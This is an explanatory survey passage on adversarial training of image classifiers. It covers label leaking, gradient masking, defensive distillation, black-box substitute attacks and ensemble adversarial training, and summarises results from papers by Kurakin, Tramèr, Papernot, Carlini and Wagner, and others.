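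He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, past the point where their accuracy against multi-step attacks collapsed. They then gave each image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation from that label, and checked whether the network's prediction matched it. A random label is correct one time in ten, and FGSM should push the prediction away from whatever label it uses, so an ordinary network would match less than 10% of the time. A network trained at a perturbation budget of 16 (on the 0 to 255 pixel scale) matched over 90% of the random labels, and one trained at 8 matched up to about 40%. The images contain no information about the random labels, so the networks must have got them from the perturbations.

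He and colleagues also found that much of this ability depended on a single channel, one of 64 feature detectors in the first layer. In a network trained at a budget of 8, they removed the channel whose output varied most. Accuracy under FGSM fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by 0.4 points. Removing the most variable channel from a network that hadn't collapsed lowered its FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points.

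### Which one-step attack to train on

Kurakin and colleagues compared several one-step attacks as training methods on ImageNet. They tested each network below with FGSM after 90,000 training steps. The entropy attack changes the image to make the network's output less certain, without aiming at or away from any particular class.

| Training attack | Uses the true label | Clean accuracy | FGSM, ε = 2 | FGSM, ε = 8 | FGSM, ε = 16 |
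|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.8% | 40.7% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| FGSM | Yes | 74.9% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM with the predicted class | No | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| Entropy | No | 76.4% | 62.8% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Toward a random class | No | 76.4% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| Toward the least likely class | No | 76.3% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| Random signs | No | 76.5% | 38.8% | 35.0% | 32.7% |

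Label leaking inflated the scores of the FGSM-trained network, which also lost the most clean accuracy. Replacing the true class with the predicted class removed the leak but gave almost no protection. At ε = 16, the resulting network scored 40.0%, against 36.7% for one without adversarial training. Training on images moved toward a random class or the least likely class raised the score to over 72% and lowered clean accuracy by about half a point.

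The result for the predicted class is strange, and the paper doesn't explain it. The predicted class is the true class on most images, so this attack usually produces the same kind of example as FGSM. A network that had only learned to read its own prediction from the perturbation should have scored far above 40%. Removing the true label from an attack evidently isn't enough to make it good for training.

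Kurakin and colleagues also tried training with two attacks that use the true label but keep the relative sizes of the gradient's entries instead of only their signs. Accuracy at ε = 16 was only 22.5% and 25.0%. They tested these networks with the least-likely-class attack, so the results aren't comparable with those in the table.

For testing with a one-step attack, they recommend replacing the true label with the predicted one, or choosing the perturbation that most changes the network's whole output distribution. For training, they recommend the random-class or least-likely-class attack. Later papers don't always separate the two. *PixelDefend* (2017) used predicted labels to generate its training examples, so that the network couldn't retrieve the true ones. With a one-step attack, that choice had given 40.0% on ImageNet. *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer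 Learning* (2019) also offers the predicted label as the remedy, without distinguishing training from testing.

### Leaks after training without the true label

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, reported label leaking in networks trained with an attack that never used the true label. They argued that label leaking is a natural result of adversarial training. This seems to contradict Kurakin and colleagues' account, in which the effect disappears once the attack stops using the true label.

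Their measurements support that account better than their wording does. Their 110-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10 with the least-likely-class attack, had a clean accuracy of 92.3%. At a budget of 16, it scored 90.7% under the least-likely-class attack and 95.2% under FGSM. The training examples were made without the true label, but the FGSM examples that raised accuracy above the clean level did use it. Kurakin and colleagues had seen a milder version of this effect. Their networks trained with the least-likely-class attack did better under some attacks as the budget grew, which they attributed to label leaking.

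The softmax formula suggests how a network could learn to read the label from a perturbation even though its training attack never used the label, but neither paper tests this explanation. The least-likely-class attack moves the image along the signs of w_LL − Σₖ pₖwₖ, where w_LL is the weight vector of the least likely class. When the model is nearly certain of one class, the sum is close to that class's weight vector, so the attack subtracts the weights of the predicted class, much as FGSM subtracts those of the true class. The predicted class is usually correct in training, so the network can learn to connect the subtracted pattern with the right answer. On a test image that the network misclassifies, the least-likely-class attack subtracts the weights of the wrong class, which doesn't help, but FGSM still subtracts those of the true class, and the network can use that pattern to correct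 its mistake.

*Label Leaking in Adversarial Training* suggests, without testing this, that the least-likely-class attack wouldn't prevent label leaking, because images of the same class tend to share a least likely class. The perturbation probably is correlated with the label, but only through the image, so it can't reveal any information about the label that the image and the model didn't already contain.

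Na and colleagues instead explained the effect through gradients. For 128 CIFAR-10 test images, they measured the correlation between the loss gradient at the clean image and the gradient at its FGSM version. In a 20-layer network trained with the recipe of Kurakin and colleagues, the average correlation became slightly negative at budgets between 1 and 3. When the two gradients point in opposite directions, moving further along the original one lowers the loss, so the attack begins to help the network. They also found that gradients at examples made with the least-likely-class attack resembled those at FGSM examples, which would explain why training on one attack affects the response to the other.

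This describes the shape of the loss and is compatible with the network inferring the label from the perturbation. If a network recognises the pattern only at full strength, its loss has to rise and then fall as the perturbation grows. In *Label Leaking in Adversarial Training*, the CIFAR-10 network's loss peaked at a small budget and was below the clean loss by ε = 6. The network's accuracy was 94.81% under FGSM and 92.12% on clean images. He and colleagues perturbed one test image with increasingly large FGSM steps, computed from each of the ten classes in turn. Small steps caused misclassifications, but near the full training budget the network predicted whichever class had been used to compute the perturbation.

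The reversal alone doesn't prove a leak. The negative correlation was small and ended at about 3, so it doesn't obviously explain a gain at a budget of 16. Mądry and colleagues also used a many-step attack and found adversarial perturbations that pointed partly against the clean image's gradient. The random-label test is better evidence because it changes the label while keeping the image fixed.

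The disagreement is partly about what "label leaking" means. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, defines it as higher accuracy on adversarial images than on clean ones. By that definition the MNIST classifier doesn't leak, although it leaked 79 labels by the original one. *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes the network as associating particular FGSM examples with the original training examples, which sounds more like memorisation. Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, say that a network leaks when it is more accurate at a larger budget than at a smaller one. By that definition the least-likely-class network on ImageNet would count as leaking, since its accuracy rose from 72.8% at ε = 2 to 73.4% at ε = 8. Kurakin and colleagues, however, used it as their example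 of a network without leaking.

### Training with the true label anyway

Vivek and colleagues kept FGSM as their training attack because it was stronger than the alternatives. They compared it with the least-likely-class and random-class attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), using adversarial examples from versions of each network saved during training. FGSM was the most damaging over a wide range of perturbation sizes, both to ordinary networks and to networks trained with any of the three attacks. Their argument has some merit because a network learns less from a weak attack, but an attack's strength against an undefended network doesn't show what happens after a network has trained on it for a long time.

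Their own method may also make it harder for the network to read the label from the perturbation. Each batch contains clean images and FGSM examples from both the current network and an earlier version of it. They saved a new version whenever the training loss fell by 0.2. An earlier version has different weights, so its pattern for a given label should differ, and a network that recognised only its own patterns would fail on these examples. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the lowest accuracy against examples from any saved version was 56.1% after ordinary FGSM training and 79.3% when training included the older versions. These scores come only from one-step attacks, so they don't show how the network would do against PGD.

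Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, did test against multi-step attacks. They described label leaking as a shortcut and tried two ways to block it. One was to start the attack from a random point, as PGD does. The other was to move the image toward the "most confusing" class, the wrong class with the highest probability. They trained six networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

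| Training attack | Random start | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Seven-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | No | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Yes | 89.8% | 55.8% | 46.4% |
| Least-likely-class | No | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Least-likely-class | Yes | 91.4% | 46.6% | 34.1% |
| Most-confusing-class | No | 86.4% | 70.7% | 37.6% |
| Most-confusing-class | Yes | 89.9% | 62.6% | 46.8% |

A network trained with FGSM without a random start correctly classified 99.1% of FGSM examples, but little more than half of the clean images and none of the images from the seven-step attack. The least-likely-class network kept its clean accuracy but also classified none of the seven-step images correctly. It scored 5.3 points higher under FGSM than on clean images, the same pattern that Na and colleagues had found.

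The most-confusing-class attack avoided both failures even without a random start, although the attacker still needs the true label to know which classes are wrong. If nearly all the probability is on two classes, one of them correct, the softmax formula gives this attack exactly the same sign pattern as FGSM. Wang and Zhang found the two about equally strong, with accuracies within three points on each of three networks, while the least-likely-class attack was much weaker. An attack can therefore depend on the label without causing a visible leak. The paper doesn't explain why changing the target helped so much when there was no random start. With a random start, training with FGSM and training with the most-confusing-class attack worked almost equally well against a seven-step attack.

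A perturbation made with a random start also carries information about the label. Wang and Zhang take one step of size ε from the random starting point and clip the result. Where the gradient is positive, a pixel with positive noise ends at +ε, and one with negative noise ends somewhere between 0 and +ε. The final change never has the opposite sign from the gradient, but its average size is only three quarters of ε. The gradient also comes from a different noisy copy of the image each time. This makes the pattern fainter and less predictable, so a network gains less by learning it.

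"Bilateral" in the title refers to perturbing the label as well as the image. The method moves some probability in the training target from the true class to the others, giving more to the classes the network considers unlikely and very little to the most confusing one. This raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 43.4% to 55.3%. With longer training and a smaller perturbation budget of 4 during training, the network reached 63.7% under a 100-step attack with a budget of 8, compared with 47.2% for the paper's own copy of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Some of that lead depended on the attack's loss function. When the attack maximised the margin between classes instead of the cross-entropy, the bilateral network's accuracy fell to 60.7%, while the PGD-trained network's didn't fall.

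Wang and Zhang saw label leaking again at larger budgets. It occurred on CIFAR-10 when they trained with budgets of 12 or 16, and was severe on ImageNet at 16, where they had to use two steps of 8. A larger budget allows a stronger pattern, which fits the much higher match rate that He and colleagues found at 16 than at 8. When He and colleagues started the single step from a point found by seven-step PGD, the network's accuracy against multi-step attacks still collapsed at a budget of 16. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* says that label leaking doesn't occur with PGD training, but this may depend on step size. At a budget of 16, He and colleagues found that multi-step training also collapsed when each step was 12 or more, and adding steps didn't prevent it.

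## What is gradient masking, and how does one-step training produce it?

The most extreme result on ImageNet comes from a network that Kurakin and colleagues trained with the least-likely-class attack. At a budget of 16 (on the 0 to 255 pixel scale), the network classified 73.9% of images correctly when that attack took one step and 1.5% when it took twenty. Label leaking can't explain this gap, because the attack never uses the true label. The explanation is gradient masking, which occurs when a model's gradients stop being useful for finding adversarial examples, although such examples still exist within the budget.

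In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) applied the term "gradient masking" to defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Its output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show an attacker how to change the input. But an attacker can build a smoothed version of the classifier, compute adversarial examples on that, and use them against the original.

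### Attacks with another model's gradients

Papernot and colleagues studied an attacker who sees only the labels a target model assigns. The attacker collects a few images, such as ten of each digit, labels them using the target, and trains a substitute network on the labeled images. The attacker then makes new images by shifting each existing one along the signs of the substitute's gradient, labels these the same way, and retrains the substitute. After several rounds, the attacker computes FGSM examples on the substitute and submits them to the target. A target network hosted by MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, misclassified 84.24% of them.

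Hiding the target's gradients doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker uses the substitute's gradients instead. To test adversarial training against it, Papernot and colleagues trained their own MNIST network, following each clean batch with a batch of FGSM examples. The perturbation budgets below are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Training budget | Attack budget | Success of FGSM computed on the target | Success of FGSM computed on the substitute and transferred |
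|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

With a training budget of 0.15 and an attack budget of 0.3, the transferred attack succeeded almost four times as often as the direct one. Access to the target's gradients should never be a disadvantage, because an attacker can always ignore them and use a substitute model. We would expect some attacks to succeed because the attack budget was twice the training budget, but that doesn't explain why the attacker without the gradients did better. A much smaller reversal of the same kind had appeared in the 2014 MNIST experiments.

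When the training budget was 0.3, the gap nearly vanished at an attack budget of 0.3, and at 0.4 the direct attack was stronger. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against very small perturbations masks gradients, while training against larger ones stops the black-box attack. Their evidence for the second claim is weak. Every attack in the table takes a single step, and a transferred attack can fail just because the substitute is a poor copy of the target. Later MNIST experiments with the same training budget found transferred attacks that worked much better.

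Researchers still check for masking by comparing attacks when they expect one to be stronger than the other. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone. PGD was stronger against every type of model except a classifier based on the Laplace kernel, which the paper concludes masks its gradients.

### Defensive distillation

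Papernot and colleagues' second case was defensive distillation, which several of them had proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The defence divides the class scores by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defence has four steps.

1. Train a network at a high temperature, for example T = 100.
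2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities, also at that temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network.

During training, the network learns to make confident predictions even after its scores are divided by 100, so the scores grow to about 100 times their usual size. At T = 1, they are not scaled back down. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the absolute values of the scores add up to an average of 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in a distilled one.

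Scores this large can make the gradient vanish. Suppose that in an ordinary network the correct class scores 8 higher than the next-highest class. The second class then has a probability of about e⁻⁸, or 0.0003, and the loss gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to that probability. If the gap is 800, the probability is about 10⁻³⁴⁷. A 32-bit number can't represent anything much smaller than 10⁻⁴⁵, so the gradient is rounded to zero. FGSM works with a tiny gradient because it uses only the signs, but zero has no sign, so FGSM returns the image unchanged.

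The 2015 paper tested distillation against an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The paper also reported that distillation shrank gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰, and treated this as evidence that the network was less sensitive to changes in its input. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distilled networks also withstood FGSM.

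Carlini and Wagner made the few-pixel attack work again by dividing the scores by T before computing the gradient and making two smaller changes. The modified attack made a distilled network misclassify 96.4% of MNIST images as the class they had chosen, changing about 36 pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network. The comparison isn't quite fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but it leaves little reason to think that distillation helped.

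Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), reports a 100% success rate with new attacks and finds that the size of the change they needed was unrelated to the temperature. It also reports that dividing the scores by T doesn't make FGSM work against distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why. Rounding to zero is therefore only part of the explanation. But Papernot and colleagues fooled distilled networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100 with FGSM examples computed on a substitute, so adversarial examples existed that FGSM missed when it used the distilled network's own gradients.

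### Two ways to reach a low training loss

Distillation masks gradients by design, because its last step leaves the scores far too large. FGSM training has no such step, so any masking must arise during learning. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained how this can happen. When training uses FGSM in place of the worst-case attack, a flexible enough network can minimise the training loss in at least two very different ways.

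- At a robust minimum, J(x_FGSM, y) ≈ max J(x + δ, y) ≈ 0, so no change within the budget produces a high loss.
- At a degenerate minimum, J(x_FGSM, y) is still close to 0, but max J(x + δ, y) is much larger. The loss is low at the point FGSM reaches and high somewhere else within the budget.

The degenerate minimum exists because the weights affect the training loss in two ways. They determine both the loss at every point and the gradient that FGSM uses to choose a perturbation. Training can therefore lower the loss by making FGSM choose harmless perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues compared this to reward hacking, in which a system does well on its formal objective in a way its designer didn't intend. A linear model has no degenerate minimum, since FGSM always finds the worst-case perturbation for it.

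The original argument is about a loss computed only on adversarial examples, but it also applies to the mixed loss, whatever the clean share α. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the mixed loss can't go below zero. A degenerate network can have a loss close to zero on both the clean input and the FGSM example, so its mixed loss is close to zero for every α. Its loss is high at a third point that neither term includes, so no choice of α rules this network out. The choice of α could still influence which kind of minimum training finds. In practice, Tramèr and colleagues trained their own networks on both clean and adversarial examples, and masking still occurred.

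An input with a single coordinate is enough to show how this works. Let the budget be 1, let d be the attacker's change, and suppose training has produced the following loss.

- From d = −1 to d = −0.1, the loss is 0.2.
- From d = −0.1 to d = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 − d.
- From d = 0.1 to d = 1, the loss rises in a straight line from 0 to 3.

The clean input, at d = 0, has a loss of 0.1, so the network gives the correct class a probability of 90%. From there, the loss rises to the left, so FGSM moves the full distance to d = −1, where the loss is 0.2 and the probability is still 82%. The maximum loss is 3, at d = 1, where the probability is 5%, so FGSM has reached about 7% of the maximum.

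The mixed loss for this input is 0.1α + 0.2(1 − α), which is between 0.1 and 0.2 for every α. A network whose loss is 0.25 across the whole interval is much more robust, because the attacker can never reduce the probability of the correct class below 78%. But its mixed loss is 0.25, so training favours the vulnerable network whatever the mixing weight.

An attacker can escape the misleading slope by taking a random step before computing the gradient. Suppose the random step uses half the budget. If it lands at d = 0.5, where the loss rises to the right, the gradient step uses the other half to reach d = 1 and a loss of 3. If it lands at d = −0.5, the gradient is zero and the attacker is stuck there with a loss of 0.2. A two-step attack that starts at the clean input and moves 0.5 each time also gets stuck at d = −0.5, because its first step follows the misleading slope.

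Real training can end in either kind of minimum. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 using only FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255, and found the outcome very unstable. One network had 67.0% accuracy on clean images, 33.5% under FGSM and 27.5% under 25-step PGD. Another had 78.0% on clean images and 73.0% under FGSM, but 0.0% under PGD. The second network was more accurate on both clean and FGSM inputs, the two kinds in the mixed loss, so adding a clean term would have increased its advantage.

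The same argument applies to any attack that can miss the worst point, since training may produce a network on which it does miss. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that TRADES, a method that combines a loss term on clean inputs with a multi-step attack, sometimes overestimates robustness, and links this to gradient masking. One-step attacks are more prone to this failure, though, because they rely on the gradient at a single point.

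### Gradients before and after training on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues looked for a degenerate minimum in practice by comparing an ordinary Inception v3 network with the one that Kurakin and colleagues had trained using the least-likely-class attack. They measured the loss on 1,000 test images.

| Measurement | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One-step loss as a share of multi-step loss | 19% | 7% |
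| Cosine similarity of one-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average size of the input gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The true maximum loss isn't known, so Tramèr and colleagues used the loss from a multi-step attack as a lower bound on it. The one-step attack reached 19% of that loss on average in the ordinary network, and 7% after adversarial training. For an Inception-ResNet v2 network trained in the same way, the figure dropped from 17% to 8%. The paper misleadingly describes the one-step attack as getting "within 19%" of the optimum, which would normally mean that it falls short by at most 19%. A change from 19% to 7% would then mean that the attack improved, but Tramèr and colleagues report that it got worse, so the figure must be a share of the optimum.

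Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Two random sign patterns with one entry for each pixel value in an ImageNet picture typically have a cosine similarity within a few thousandths of zero. The ordinary network's 0.13 is therefore low but still far above chance. The 0.02 measured after adversarial training is also well above chance, though by much less, and it means that the one-step attack's direction is only very slightly aligned with the one a multi-step attack finds.

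The gradient grew from 0.10 to 0.17, which is evidence against the possibility that the one-step attack was weak because the loss had become flat around the image. A flatter loss would be good for robustness, but it should have shrunk the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues also plotted the loss in two directions, one along the signs of the network's own gradient and the other along those of a different Inception network's gradient. The loss curved sharply close to the image, and the local slope was a poor guide to where the loss was high further away.

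A low cosine similarity between FGSM and PGD perturbations doesn't prove that a network learned to mask its gradients, because an undefended network can have one too. On CIFAR-10, Gomes found a similarity of 0.79 in a network trained with PGD, 0.22 in one trained with the least-likely-class attack and 0.07 in one trained with FGSM, all at a budget of 16/255. But the similarity was also only 0.06 in an undefended network trained for 100 epochs. The size of the gradient separated these cases better. It was 0.008 for the PGD-trained network, 0.07 for the undefended one, 0.24 for the least-likely-class network and 0.74 for the FGSM-trained one.

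Gomes also measured how the loss changed along the gradient from each image. The loss rose quickly and stayed high in an undefended network, and rose slowly in a network trained with PGD. In networks with masked gradients, it rose sharply close to the image and then fell rapidly, so a small step along the gradient raised the loss more than the large step that one-step attacks take.

### A random step before the gradient

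The misleading slopes are close to the image, so an attacker might avoid them by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built a one-step attack on this idea. In its least-likely-class version, it computes

x₁ = x + r · (random signs)

x' = x₁ − (ε − r) · sign(∇J(x₁, y_LL))

where r is the size of the random step, which they set to half of ε. The attack still computes only one gradient. Against a linear model, it would do about half as much damage as the ordinary one-step attack, because the random part of the perturbation mostly cancels out and only half the budget is left for the part that follows the gradient. If it does more damage than the ordinary attack, the gradient at the starting point must have been a poor guide.

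The table gives error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images for attacks with a budget of 16/256, or almost 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Higher error rates mean stronger attacks.

| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, adversarial | Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| One-step least-likely-class | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
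| The same, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| One-step with a random first step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two-step least-likely-class | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of images under a direct one-step attack, which uses the network's own gradient. This was only 4.6 points more than on clean images. Its error rate was 36.3% on adversarial examples made with Inception v4, and 64.8% when the direct attack took a random step before computing the gradient. The network and the perturbation limit were the same in all three tests, and both direct attacks computed a single gradient. Most of the network's apparent protection against one-step attacks therefore depended on the attacker starting from the clean image.

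The random first step also raised the error more than a second gradient step did, which gave 58.3%. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the gradients near the image were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. This was true of Inception v3, but against the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 the two-step attack was stronger, with an error of 41.6% to 37.5%. The random step also helped the attack against both ordinary networks, so even ordinary training leaves the loss less smooth close to the data. But the effect was smaller, adding about 10 points to the error of the ordinary Inception v3, compared with 38 points for the adversarially trained one.

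The transfer results also undermine Kurakin and colleagues' hope that one-step training would at least protect against attackers without access to the network. Transferred one-step examples raised the trained Inception v3's error 14.3 points above its clean error, three times the increase from direct ones. Training did provide some protection, since the same transferred examples caused a 43.8% error rate in the ordinary network, 7.5 points higher than in the trained one. But this improvement is much smaller than the apparent 43-point improvement under the direct one-step attack.

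Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial examples computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 gave Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples from the ordinary Inception v3. They took this as a sign that training had made the attack itself worse, since examples computed on a network that had simply learned to resist strong perturbations might still fool other networks. Poor transfer isn't conclusive on its own, because strong attacks can transfer badly too. Adding a random first step made the one-step attack much stronger against the trained Inception v3 when the examples were computed on that network. But when they were computed on Inception v4, the trained network's error rate was only 31.4%, below the 36.3% for the plain one-step attack.

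The remaining vulnerability was very uneven across images. For each of 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues searched for up to 100 perturbations that were at right angles to one another, followed the gradient closely and caused an error. At budgets of 10 or more, they found none for about 80% of images on the trained Inception v3, which is consistent with masking because the search relied on the gradient. For most of the other images, they found at least 90. An attacker who follows the gradient and averages over images could therefore easily conclude that the network is fairly robust.

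### Smaller networks and input dropout

Masking also occurs in small networks. Tramèr and colleagues trained several small MNIST networks with FGSM at a budget of 0.3 (on the 0 to 1 scale), computing the attack from the predicted class to avoid label leaking. They trained one convolutional network with input dropout, which sets a random fifth of the pixels to zero during training, and a copy without it. The two left columns give FGSM's loss as a share of the loss from a strong multi-step attack.

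| Network | Loss share, ordinary training | Loss share, adversarial training | Error under FGSM | Error under FGSM with a random step | Highest error under transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 17% | 0% | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| Second convolutional design, with input dropout | 25% | 8% | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| The same design, without input dropout | 23% | 1% | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
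| Convolutional, with tanh units | 25% | 0% | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
| Fully connected | 49% | 16% | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

In every network without input dropout, FGSM computed on the network itself was the weakest of the three attacks. The tanh network misclassified 3.7% of those examples, but 29.3% of the ones transferred from a network of another design. Papernot and colleagues held that training with a budget of 0.3 stops the black-box attack, and their transferred attack succeeded on only 1.31% of inputs at that budget. The 29.3% rate is hard to reconcile with their view. They used a substitute that learned from the target's labels, while Tramèr and colleagues used networks trained on the real training set. The 1.31% rate was therefore probably due more to the weakness of the substitute than to the robustness of the target.

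The fully connected network kept the highest loss share after adversarial training, at 16%. Tramèr and colleagues thought this was because the network had stayed close to linear, so FGSM approximated the worst case better. The network still showed signs of masking, since adding a random step before FGSM raised its error rate from 25.5% to 47.5%.

With input dropout, the direct attack was slightly stronger than the one with a random step, and both were stronger than any transferred attack. Without dropout, the same design had an error rate of only 4.3% under FGSM but 40.6% with a random step. Tramèr and colleagues suggested that dropping random pixels makes the training perturbations more varied, so no single misleading slope works against all of them. Dropout in the middle layers didn't have this effect. Input dropout also slowed training considerably and helped the other designs only marginally.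 Tramèr and colleagues didn't use it on ImageNet, where earlier work had found that it lowers accuracy significantly.

Randomising the one-step attack wasn't enough either, because a network can evidently learn to defeat the randomised attack without becoming robust. After 100 epochs of training on examples from the random-step attack, the first convolutional network classified more than 90% of such examples correctly, but its accuracy against PGD with 20 steps was 18.0%.

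### When masking begins

Gradient masking develops over the course of FGSM training. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, followed a wide 28-layer network as it trained on CIFAR-10. After 4,000 weight updates, FGSM and PGD examples with a budget of 8/255 produced nearly the same average loss, so FGSM was still a good substitute for the stronger attack. After 60,000 updates, PGD produced a much higher loss than FGSM.

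They also measured the distance between the network's class scores for one-step and multi-step examples made from the same image. This distance was small at first and began to grow after about 8,000 updates, but in a network trained with PGD it stayed relatively small throughout. By the end of FGSM training, the loss no longer rose steadily as the attack's budget increased, although it did in the PGD-trained network.

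This timing is consistent with masking being learned. Early in training, FGSM examples are hard, and the network has to change its answers to reduce the loss. Later, it can reduce the loss more easily by further changing the gradient. Once the attack stops finding harmful points, they disappear from the training data, so the network is no longer trained to classify them correctly.

### Masking without label leaking

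Label leaking and gradient masking often occur together, and both inflate a network's score under one-step attacks. In label leaking, the perturbation carries information about the true label that the network can use to classify the image. Gradient masking comes from the shape of the loss, with the gradient at the clean image leading away from points where the loss is high. Training on the least-likely-class attack still produced masking in both ImageNet networks, even though that attack can't add information about the true label.

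Gomes trained CIFAR-10 networks with each attack at a budget of 16/255, which makes the two effects easier to compare. All four columns of the table give accuracy on test images, and the three attacks in the table use the same budget. The gradient-free attack, SPSA, estimates a useful direction by trying small random changes and observing the output.

| Training attack | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 25 steps | Gradient-free attack |
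|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.0% | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Least-likely-class | 70.5% | 53.5% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| PGD | 53.5% | 27.0% | 23.0% | 30.0% |

The FGSM-trained network was 17.5 points more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, the usual sign of label leaking. The least-likely-class network didn't show this sign, since it was 17 points less accurate under FGSM than on clean images. Both networks failed almost completely against PGD and the gradient-free attack. The gradient-free result is especially clear evidence of masking, because an attack that doesn't use the gradient did far more damage than FGSM. Against the PGD-trained network, PGD was the strongest attack, as is normal. The accuracies come in steps of half a point, which suggests that Gomes used only about 200 images, but the gaps are much too large for the small sample to matter.

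PGD also uses gradients and still defeated both one-step networks, so the gradients must have been useful somewhere. They were misleading at or near the clean image, where a one-step attack computes its only gradient, and became useful again further away. Distillation, by contrast, can make the gradient zero over a wide region.

Every label leak, as Kurakin and colleagues define it, also involves a missed adversarial example. The example made without the true label is within the perturbation budget and fools the network, so the attack that used the true label failed to find an error that exists. But an attack can also miss an adversarial example without revealing anything about the label.

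Label leaking and gradient masking therefore need different remedies. Removing the true label from the attack prevents that attack from leaking it, but doesn't make the gradient point toward the worst perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues took this precaution in their MNIST experiments, but adding a random first step to FGSM still raised the error rate by at least 12 percentage points in each of the four networks trained without input dropout.

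## Do stronger or borrowed attacks during training prevent gradient masking?

One-step training leads to gradient masking because the attack is computed from the gradient of the network being trained, so training can lower the loss by making that gradient misleading. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues addressed this by computing some of the training attacks on other models, whose gradients are unaffected by the network's training. The same year, Mądry and colleagues kept using the network's own gradient but recomputed it at each of many steps from a random starting point, so a misleading gradient is much less likely to weaken the attack.

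### Borrowed perturbations

Tramèr and colleagues' method, ensemble adversarial training, starts with a few ordinary networks, trained in advance, whose weights stay fixed. Each training step then goes as follows.

1. Choose a source at random, either one of the fixed networks or the network in training.
2. Compute one-step least-likely-class examples on that source for half of the images in the batch.
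3. Replace those images with their perturbed versions and update the network in training on the whole batch.

Inception v3 was trained separately with two sets of fixed networks. The first set had an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet (another image-classification design), and the second added an Inception-ResNet v2. The network in training therefore supplied its own attack in about a third of the batches with the first set and a quarter with the second.

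A borrowed example x' doesn't depend on the weights of the network in training, so the network can lower its loss on x' only by classifying it better. In the degenerate minimum, the network's weights lower the loss by causing the attack to produce a harmless x'. This is still possible in batches where the attack uses the network in training, so this method should reduce masking but not remove it.

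Resisting borrowed examples is useful only if it carries over to examples from models the defender has never seen. Tramèr and colleagues supported this with a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one kind of data and used on another. With N training examples, it bounds the gap with high probability:

|training loss − loss under a future attack| ≤ discrepancy + 2R + a term of order 1/√N

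R measures how flexible the class of networks is, and it goes to zero as N grows. The discrepancy compares how often two networks in the class agree on examples from a borrowed attack with how often they agree on examples from the future attack. It is the largest such difference over all pairs, averaged over the borrowed sources. If the future attack resembles the borrowed ones, the discrepancy is small, and the network should do about as well as it did in training.

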